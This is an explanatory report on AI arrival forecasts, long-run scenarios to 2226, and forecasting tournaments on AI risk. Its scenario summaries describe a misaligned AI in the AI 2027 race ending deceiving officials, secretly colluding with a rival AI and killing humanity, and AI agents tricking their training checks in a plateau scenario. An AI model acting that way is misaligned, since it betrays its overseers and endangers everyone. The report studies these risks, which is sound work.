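# The next 200 years of humanity and AI: long-run scenarios and how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives

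## What a forecast of the next 200 years has to assume

A long-range forecast of humanity and artificial intelligence (AI) describes what the world could be like in a century or two if machines come to do most of what people do. The year it describes is its horizon, which here is usually 2226, two hundred years after 2026. To describe that year, forecasters have to make assumptions, most of them about much earlier events.

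A forecast of the next 200 years has to assume an arrival date for advanced AI, the year in which it becomes powerful enough to change civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. This assumption gets most of the public attention. The forecast also needs a transition speed, which AI researchers often call takeoff speed. This is how long the world takes to change after that year, and it could be months or many decades. The third assumption is the growth path, meaning how fast output, energy use or population rises once AI does most of the work, and when that growth stops. Physics sets an outer limit, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth or, much higher, the total output of the Sun. Finally, the forecast has to assume which features of the world at the time of arrival will persist. Some feature, such as who rules or by what values, may become very likely to last for a very long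 time, a state known as lock-in. Or its effects may fade until the later world is the same as it would have been without it.

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI of this kind arrives in 2050. The first expects a five-year transition and then explosive growth, which usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. She thinks physical limits will stop this growth when the economy is a million times its 2050 size. At 30% a year, output doubles about every two years and eight months, so her economy reaches that limit shortly before 2110 and stays there for more than a century. She also thinks that whoever holds power in 2055 will keep it. The second forecaster expects laws, factories and habits to take forty years to adjust, with growth of about 3% a year throughout. In his 2226, the economy is some 180 times its 2050 size and still growing,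 and the governments of 2050 are as far in the past as those of 1850 are now. The two worlds differ in wealth by a factor of more than 5,000, and the arrival date explains none of this difference because both forecasters assume the same one. If AI arrived in 2100 instead, the first forecaster's economy would still reach its limit before 2160, so her world would be just as rich in 2226.

### What counts as arrival

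Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are called AI timelines. They are hard to compare because forecasters choose different events. This report uses the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, offers some more concrete tests: whether AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals were not the ones people meant it to have), whether it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or whether it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI might meet these tests years apart, so even this definition allows a range of arrival dates.

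Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is usually defined by what a system can do, regardless of its effects on the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher bar. It requires an AGI to be on sale and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from below but hard to locate once hikers are inside it. He notes that a February 2026 article in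 *Nature* argued that current systems already qualify. He would set the bar a bit higher, but calls the matter debatable.

Forecast dates for advanced AI can differ by decades depending on which event is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Framing a question about the same event differently can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

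Part of the delay between AGI and a transformed world is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first working version into ordinary use. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. He expects the step from AGI to superhuman AI to take less time than diffusion, so in most of his futures superhuman systems exist while employers are still adopting human-level ones. Ord described a related delay to Robert Wiblin in July 2026. He said a new superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate who could learn any job but has no experience. Ord guessed that reaching senior-level performance could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job, and remarked that one can infer little from this about how transformed the world would be 50 years on. Over two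 centuries, such a lag matters little unless something that happens during it has permanent effects.

### Where arrival forecasts stand

A forecaster who is unsure when an event will happen can spread probability over many years, which gives a probability distribution. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the median arrival date as the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the forecaster expects the truth to fall outside it one time in five. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition is true.

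The table lists four recent forecasts and the event each one concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. His figures are the ones Ord reported in March. Sentinel is a forecasting team that pools its members' estimates.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
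| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence: AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2039, if nobody slows AI down and no catastrophe intervenes | 2028 to 2050 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

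Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI soon, yet his forecast has a long tail of later dates. It peaks in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that advanced AI would arrive by then, and he put 24% of the probability after early 2037.

The expert panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, gave an 80% chance that the event happens before 2100. Its median year of 2050 assumes that the event does happen before then. Without that assumption, the even-odds year is somewhere in the later 2050s, though this estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast. The institute's superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, and their median under the same assumption was 2047.

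Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, have changed the most. The average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year window, according to a graph Ord takes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Sarma and colleagues, counting the five years from 2025, note that the forecast fell even for versions of the question that require robotics.

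Ord's, Kokotajlo's and the panel's figures all date from before November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the pace of research inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote. The update focuses on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the authors now think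 it is likely to happen during 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

They reached the new dates in two ways. Simple extrapolations of research skill, staff productivity and the share of tasks that AI handles gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also took their existing model of AI progress and kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up they derive from METR's report, about 1.7 times from AI alone. The median date in those futures was February 2027. In the most aggressive version of that model, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance. The earlier forecast was less than three months old, so such a large error is a reason to treat the new one as tentative too. The report on Anthropic influenced the revision most, but its published version leaves out some of the key findings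 behind METR's conclusions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Not everyone moved as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. He adds that the length of task it completes reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts projected. Naam and METR studied different companies and measured different things, so both could be right.

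Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which automated research feeds on itself until it produces superintelligence. The evidence for an explosion is weaker because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up. A forecaster could therefore move the expected arrival date forward by years and barely change the expected speed of the transition.

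The earliest dates are also conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A treaty, a law or a voluntary pause would delay the real date, and these forecasts do not account for the chance of any of them.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability widely over when advanced AI will arrive, rather than take a side in the usual argument about whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people still disagree, and anyone who holds a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that an equally informed opponent sees things more clearly, although that happens about half the time. The people who disagree are also unsure of their own forecasts. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave very different median dates for AI able to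 replace 99% of remote jobs, yet their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks a simple blend of the three would make a respectable forecast. He also found that every one of the leading estimates gathered that year by the research group Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

He draws practical conclusions from this. A listener who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five, when the forecaster may mean a one in ten chance that advanced AI arrives within a year and a one in ten chance that it takes more than 25. Ministers shouldn't treat a wide range as permission to pick whichever year is convenient, just as a mayor shouldn't ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. Planners also have to consider that if AI arrives later, other governments, companies and technologies will be in place.

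The most serious objection is that disagreement justifies a wide distribution only while the evidence cannot show who is right. If METR's findings hold up, the people who expected early arrival were reading the evidence better, and averaging their view with that of people who expected the 2040s discards information. This is partly right, and anyone who held Ord's distribution in March should probably now put more weight on the next few years. But Lifland and colleagues, though evidently alarmed, still leave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work comes in 2028 or later, before counting any deliberate slowdown. Expert opinion has also changed direction repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which compiles individual forecasts, shows people moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first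 months of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that during the latest shift Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. Measuring one company's pace also does little to rule out the far tail, in which a moratorium, a war or a technical obstacle delays advanced AI for decades.

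A person can accept the wide distribution of arrival dates and still act mainly on the early ones. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early arrival has advantages because it is more concrete, more neglected and directed at the period when society is least prepared. He objects to everyone focusing on early arrival. This dispute matters much more for choosing a career than for forecasting 2226, because the urgency of preparing for an early arrival is not evidence that it is likely.

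### Five arrival cases

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of advanced AI runs from about 2029 to about 2126, which covers about half the time between now and 2226. A single date can't represent a range that wide, so the later sections use five cases: arrival in 2030, 2050, 2100 or 2150, and no arrival by 2226. The four dated cases leave 196, 176, 126 and 76 years between arrival and 2226.

The cases are far from equally likely. The 2030 case is later than the dates Lifland and colleagues now give for their milestones, and in March Ord put the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. The 2050 case matches the expert panel's conditional median. The panel puts only 20% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. Ord puts about 10% on everything beyond 2126, which includes both the 2150 case and the case of no arrival. The late and no-arrival cases are still worth working through because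 they provide a comparison for the early ones.

The cases are conditional forecasts, so comparing them can mislead about the effect of AI's arrival date. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a known flaw in such forecasts. People who ask what the economy will do if a given party wins an election usually want to know what the victory would cause, but a conditional forecast does not isolate that. A world in which transformative AI comes only in 2150 has probably been through something that delayed it for more than a century, such as a lasting ban, a great war or a long run of technical failure. If that world looks different in 2226 from one in which AI arrived in 2030, some of the difference will be due to the ban or the war rather than the arrival date.

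## Written scenarios of the world after advanced AI

A scenario describes one way the future could go. Some scenarios follow companies and governments month by month, while others describe the resulting world without dating it. They cover who holds power after advanced AI arrives, how people live, and whether any people are left, whereas a forecast of arrival gives only a year. Nearly all scenarios fit into two broader classifications of humanity's long-run future, with or without AI.

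### Four families and four trajectories

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, divided humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. On a plateau, technology stops improving at or somewhat above its present level. Posthumanity means any radical change in the human condition, with or without changes to human biology. Examples include a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with minds well beyond the current human maximum.

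He thinks collapse and plateau are unlikely to last. Endless cycles of collapse and recovery need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, yet too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle carries some chance of extinction or of escape from the pattern, the cycles eventually end. A lasting plateau needs a barrier that blocks every route to radical change, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Without one, every country would have to choose to give up the research, and every later generation would have to keep to that decision for tens of thousands of years.

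Much of this reasoning is weaker over only two hundred years. A ban on AI research only has to last until 2226 to shape the world of that year, and a civilisation that collapsed in 2120 could easily still be rebuilding then. Bostrom thinks a few hundred years might be enough for the four families to play out, but his arguments against the two middle ones are stronger over longer periods.

Bostrom mostly reported other people's estimates of extinction risk. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, or about 13% over two centuries if the yearly risk is constant. Leslie relied partly on the doomsday argument, a contested statistical argument about how long humanity is likely to last. Bostrom also warned of publication bias, since people who think the danger is grave are more likely to write books about it.

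His technological completion conjecture is more directly relevant to the arrival date. It holds that if research never effectively stops, civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, delaying AI changes when civilisation obtains these capabilities, but not which ones it eventually obtains. A delay could still change how people use them. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so it can't be used to predict which capabilities civilisation will have by 2226.

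Ten years later, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues proposed four classes of trajectory in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019). On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable and present trends continue. Catastrophe trajectories include both extinction and disasters that leave survivors. Technological transformation trajectories put civilisation on a fundamentally different course, and astronomical trajectories take it beyond Earth. One future can belong to more than one class, since an AI breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to the settlement of space.

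Baum and colleagues consider the next millions and billions of years, but some of their analysis applies to the next two centuries. They tentatively judge that if a catastrophe destroyed industry, survivors would have about an even chance of ever redeveloping it. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and people have already burned the cheapest fossil fuels. If a catastrophe destroyed industry in 2100, most people could therefore still be farmers in 2226.

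They also describe the effects of a late technological transformation. If growth continues without limit, or stops at a fixed date, the delay leaves civilisation permanently smaller than it would have been. A delayed civilisation catches up only if growth stops at a fixed size, as the first forecaster's economy did in the earlier example. How much the arrival date matters in 2226 therefore depends on what eventually stops growth and whether growth has stopped by then.

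### An economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and one of Baum's co-authors, has described one possible world in unusual detail. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) assumes that the first cheap human-level AI will come from copying human brains. Engineers scan a brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model of it on a computer. The emulation, or "em", thinks and behaves like the person they scanned, but its owner can duplicate it and run it at different speeds.

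Most of Hanson's scenario follows from cheap copying. An employer can train one em and make a million copies of it, so the supply of skilled workers no longer depends on births or schools. Competition pushes wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, and the economy doubles every few weeks. Hanson bases this rate on the time factories need to duplicate their own mass and on a trend across past eras of growth.

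Humans can't earn wages in this economy, so they live off what they own. Their share of the world's wealth falls while the total they own rises quickly. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times larger after a year. If humans owned everything at the start of the year and a thousandth of everything at the end, they would still be about four times richer. Anyone who started with no assets would have gained nothing, which is why Hanson recommends that people hold assets or insurance before this economy arrives.

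The em era might last only a year or two, but a typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so ems would experience it as a thousand years or more. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said he did not know what would come next. He did not expect ems soon, but thought the change could take as little as five years once it began.

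Hanson suggests that ems might treat humans as workers now treat retired people, whom they rarely rob or kill. A critique on Econlib (2016) argues that conflict is much more likely, because ems would outnumber humans and develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations. Small risks per generation would also add up quickly in human time, since two calendar years would contain two thousand em years, or 80 generations of 25 years. If each generation carried an illustrative 1% risk of a war against humans, the risk over the two calendar years would be about 55%. The comparison with retired people also has a weakness, since most retired people have children and can vote.

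Hanson expected ems (emulations of human brains) within perhaps a century. A delay of fifty years would change little in his description of the em world, because he derives it from the economics of copying. But the delay might change how that world begins. Ems need fast computers, brain scanners and good models of brain cells, and he expects a broad transition only if computers are the last to be ready. Another fifty years of falling computing prices would make computers less likely to be last.

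More seriously, other kinds of AI would have had fifty more years to improve. Hanson assumes that they will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. This is now the scenario's weakest assumption, because most forecasters expect AGI well within his century, and their forecasts do not depend on brain scanning. Some of the economics could still apply to AI not copied from a brain, since its owners could also duplicate trained workers at low cost. The ems' religions, friendships and office habits, which fill much of the book, would not carry over.

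### Finished worlds without dates

The physicist Max Tegmark took the opposite approach in *Life 3.0* (2017), which briefly describes twelve possible outcomes without choosing between them. In two of them, humans live peacefully alongside cyborgs and uploaded minds, under strong property rights in one case and with no private property in the other. In four more, a single AI has power over humanity. It might rule openly as a benevolent dictator, help people while hiding its existence, do nothing except prevent rival superintelligences, or keep some humans like zoo animals. In another, humans confine a superintelligence and use it as a tool. In two others, AI replaces humans, either by force or as heirs whom they accept. In the last three, superintelligence never arrives, because a surveillance state forbids it, because society returns to simpler technology, or because humanity destroys itself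 first.

Tegmark compares his twelve scenarios by asking, among other things, whether humans still exist, whether they are in control, and whether they are safe and happy. The chapter covers the next 10,000 years but gives no dates for the scenarios. A fifty-year delay in superintelligence would therefore leave the scenarios unchanged, but it could change how likely each one is, because a surveillance state would have more time to form or a war more time to break out.

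Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, derives ten outcomes from questions such as whether AI becomes vastly better than people at almost all cognitive tasks, and whether its makers can give it their values. In two of these outcomes, AI spreads through the economy without becoming superintelligent. In one, it still needs people to work alongside it, and most of them are fine. In the other, it automates almost every job, and all income comes from capital or welfare, so a person's place in society depends on the capital they owned when the change came. If nothing later redistributed that capital, who owned it at the time could still affect families' positions in 2226, which would be a form of lock-in.

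Borretti gives no arrival dates, so they hardly matter on this map. He allows for an international agreement to stop superintelligent AI. If it failed, for example after fifty years, the world would return to his starting question and face the same set of futures. He also suggests that an AI that ruled by good values at first might drift away from them over millions of years.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which AI is safe, governance is good, and technology has come close to its physical limits, and he asks what people would do in it. The loss of paid work is the easier problem, since people could fill their time with sport, study or raising children. The harder problem is that almost no effort of any kind would be necessary. A drug could replace exercise, a machine could teach children better than their parents, and a direct change to the brain could replace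 years of study.

Bostrom argues that several things could still make life worth living, including pleasure, rich experience and activities valued for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game, or keep up traditions and promises that only they can honour. This is mainly a philosophical argument about value, so moving the arrival date by fifty years would not change the argument, but it could affect whether it applies to anyone alive in 2226. If AI arrived in 2100 and the transition took a century, the solved world would be about 25 years old by then. If AI arrived in 2150, most practical problems might remain.

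### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for the events in its scenario. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, and progress speeds up sharply during 2027. The company's researchers then find evidence that their newest system is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a Chinese rival is only months behind.

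In the race ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs a successor loyal to it, wins the trust of officials, and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. It directs the building of more and more robots and factories. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons, and by 2035 its machines are spreading through the solar system.

In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the suspect system, and the researchers build new systems whose reasoning they can check. The United States and China reach an agreement, and by about 2030 people are rich and beginning to settle space. Humans remain in control, although a small group has gained enormous power over everyone else.

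If AI of this kind arrived in 2077 instead, most of the plot would change. The companies and officials would be different, the leading countries might be too, and researchers might have solved the suspected misalignment problem decades earlier. The consequences for 2226 depend less on the date. If AI kills everyone, no humans are alive in 2226, whether it happened in 2030 or 2080. In the slowdown ending, the settlement of space would be about 146 years old in 2226 instead of 196. The extra fifty years could mainly change the chance of each ending, because people would have longer to learn how to control such systems.

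### Losing control without a takeover

In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humans could lose power without anyone seizing it. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. Firms that leave decisions to AI outcompete the rest, governments depend less on their citizens, and AI produces more of the culture that shapes what people want. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Humans may end up with no real influence over their own institutions and no way to regain it.

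In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other lesser harms to accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both scenarios underestimate conflict. In both, feedback loops only make matters worse, and societies move towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, with different results in different countries.

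The opposition might start before the technology is ready. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could lead to a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, years before anyone builds the technology. If he is right, forecasting that AI will arrive early could help delay it by alarming people enough to stop it.

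This is a fair criticism of the scenarios as written, though Jedlička gives little reason to expect the opposition to win. He uses his historical parallels mainly to illustrate recurring patterns. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that people lose leverage as they lose their roles, so a strike by workers whom nobody needs would achieve little. Opposition would have to succeed early, while employers and governments still depended on people, and a fast transition would leave less time for it.

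Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, but the process is slow, so starting fifty years later could make a large difference to the world in 2226. If it takes a century and begins in 2100, humans will have had no influence for 26 years by 2226. If it begins in 2150, about a quarter of it will remain, and people may still be able to reverse it. A later start would also give institutions more time to prepare.

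### A plateau that ends in 2029

Unlike most of the scenarios so far, the plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* assumes that AI progress levels off. In it, developers run out of high-quality data, so extra computing power brings steadily smaller gains. AI agents learn to trick the automated checks used to train them. Businesses take years to adopt AI for complex work, and investors lose patience.

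The centre gives this scenario two endings. In one, one last enormous training run yields only modest progress, and AI companies' share prices fall sharply. By 2029, AI is a cheap and familiar tool. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and outsiders remove its safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, and governments ban openly publishing large models. By mid-2029 the world has settled into constant vigilance, and AI is more capable than the word "plateau" suggests.

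In this scenario, progress has flattened further by late 2026. METR's November report on Anthropic is evidence against this. Progress could still stall even if research speeds up, but the scenario's early dates now look wrong. Its account of slow adoption could prove more accurate, and it resembles the view of AI as a normal technology that takes decades to spread.

We could infer little about 2226 even from a correct account of 2029. Bostrom uses "plateau" to mean a permanent halt, while the Centre for Future Generations uses it to mean a pause of a few years. Transformative AI never arrives within the centre's scenario, so the scenario is consistent with arrival in either 2050 or 2100. The later date would only lengthen the period before arrival that the centre doesn't describe.

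### How far ahead the scenarios reach

| Scenario | Assumed arrival | Transition speed | Last year described | Position of humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: copied minds | Within about a century of 2016 | Possibly five years, then an em era of a year or two | No year given; stops with the em era | Retired and collectively rich |
| Tegmark: twelve outcomes | No date | Varies | No year given; the chapter covers 10,000 years | Anything from masters of AI to extinct |
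| Borretti: ten futures | No date | Varies | No year given | From working alongside AI to extinct |
| *Deep Utopia* | No date | Not specified | No year given | Safe, with no need to make an effort |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2027 | About three years | 2035 | Extinct |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2027 to 2028 | A few years | About 2030 | Rich, with a few people holding great power |
| Kulveit and colleagues: gradual disempowerment | No date | Slow | No year given | Without influence over institutions |
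| Centre for Future Generations: plateau | Not by 2029 | Does not apply | 2029 | In charge, with AI as a tool or a threat |

None of the dated scenarios reaches 2226. Hanson's ends with the em era, which could reach 2100 only if ems arrive late in the period he allows. *AI 2027* and the plateau scenario end within a decade of the present. The works by Tegmark, Borretti, Bostrom, and Kulveit and colleagues are undated, so any of them might describe 2226, or a year long before or after it.

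This leaves a gap of roughly two centuries between the dated stories and 2226, which readers can fill only by adding assumptions. Someone who starts from the slowdown ending, for example, has to decide whether the small group that controls AI in 2030 still has successors in power six or seven generations later, because the ending leaves this open.

### Why a detailed story is less probable than a vague one

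Written scenarios are subject to the conjunction problem, which is that each specific claim an author adds lowers the probability that the whole scenario is true, or at best leaves it unchanged. This is because two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will do most of today's work by 2126. She then adds four details, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

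| Claim | Chance, given the claims above it | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of today's work by 2126 | 80% | 80% |
| It first did so before 2060 | 60% | 48% |
| Companies from one country led the way | 50% | 24% |
| The transition took less than five years | 40% | 9.6% |
| Most people now live on income from capital | 50% | 4.8% |

Each detail is plausible, but the full story has less than a 5% chance of happening. Adding ten more details, each 90% likely given the rest, would lower that to below 2%, and a published scenario can easily contain hundreds of details.

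People tend to judge a detailed scenario more likely than a simpler one, because details make a story easier to imagine. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

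Scenario writers know that a detailed forecast is unlikely to be entirely right. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with the economist Hanson, Fitch cites Hanson's estimate that his forecast has less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate. Hanson explains that he fixes a set of defining assumptions and works out what would follow, so the details are conditional forecasts. If low wages do follow from cheap copying, adding them to the scenario barely lowers its probability. This is a good defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't make the starting assumptions more likely. A reader who gives ems a 5% chance of arriving before other human-level AI should give Hanson's whole scenario a probability below 5%.

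Others defend scenarios because they are useful. The Centre for Future Generations wants officials to test policies against all ten of its endings, and a policy that works in most of them is worth having even if none comes true. The *AI 2027* team has argued that writing out events step by step exposes gaps that a vague forecast can hide, and it invited critics to write rival scenarios. Both arguments support writing detailed scenarios without giving a reason to believe any of them. A single vivid scenario that reaches a wide audience may well crowd out the others.

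A scenario can get many details wrong and still be right about what matters. Most of *AI 2027* would still hold if the two rival countries were different, but almost none of it would if AI could not speed up AI research. Identifying the few assumptions a scenario depends on is therefore more informative than counting its correct details.

Vague claims are safer but can become empty. The future will almost certainly fall into one of Bostrom's four families, so knowing that it will tells us little. Bostrom does give a reason to think that some useful claims about the distant future are possible. An observer may not know where a traveller will be an hour into a journey but still be able to predict that she will have arrived after five. Many routes can lead to the same place, and their probabilities add up. If twenty incompatible stories each have a 2% chance of coming true, and all of them end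 with AI doing most of the work in 2226, that outcome has at least a 40% chance, even though each story is very unlikely.

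## Surveys and forecasting tournaments that reach 2100 and beyond

Many different scenarios can lead to the same outcome, so some researchers ask people only how likely the outcome is. Surveys collect quick answers from many people, while forecasting tournaments give fewer people weeks or months to argue and reward those who do well. Very few of either include questions about years after 2100. The main ones that do collected their answers between 2022 and 2024 and are mostly about disasters, with little about how people would live.

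### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including some 30 on AI. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued with teammates, and the institute gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

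| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers could not reward accuracy directly. For every question about a year after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The people whose predictions came closest scored highest. If careful people's estimates tend towards the truth, someone trying to predict those estimates has a reason to look for the truth too.

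Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for knowing the group whose forecasts they are predicting. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity. This matters because high scorers tended to give low estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Hadshar thinks these lower figures would deserve extra weight if reciprocal scores track long-range accuracy, but so far there is only evidence that they track short-range accuracy.

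Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, mentions one about when AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters expected 2035 and the experts 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute scored the questions resolved by that year and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, although neither group was clearly more accurate across all subjects. Accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to a participant's view of long-run extinction risk, so the results don't favour either the high or the low estimates for 2100.

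A participant whose low estimate depended on slow progress in AI should still probably raise it. But the teams that doubted AI would kill everyone also pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and a mathematics medal is not evidence about either point.

### Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants for forecasts that reach 2200, assuming that AGI had arrived by 2070. AGI here meant AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that had changed the world as much as such AI would. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The 23 AI experts gave 6% and 7%. On these medians, the superforecasters expect most of the risk to come after 2100, at least thirty years after AGI arrives, while the experts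 expect most of it before then.

Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 1% with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI by 2100 without any assumption about AGI. She concludes that assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples their estimate. But the later question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it, which weakens the comparison. The tournament's superforecasters had already put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so anyone who took the later question literally might hardly have changed their estimate.

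The institute also asked for forecasts on the condition that, by 2070, world output in some year would be at least 15% above its previous record. The superforecasters' answers stayed the same, while the experts' fell to 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200. The institute didn't ask a matching question about arrival in 2100 or 2150, so we can't tell from these forecasts whether the participants thought a later arrival would be safer.

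### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after the tournament, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

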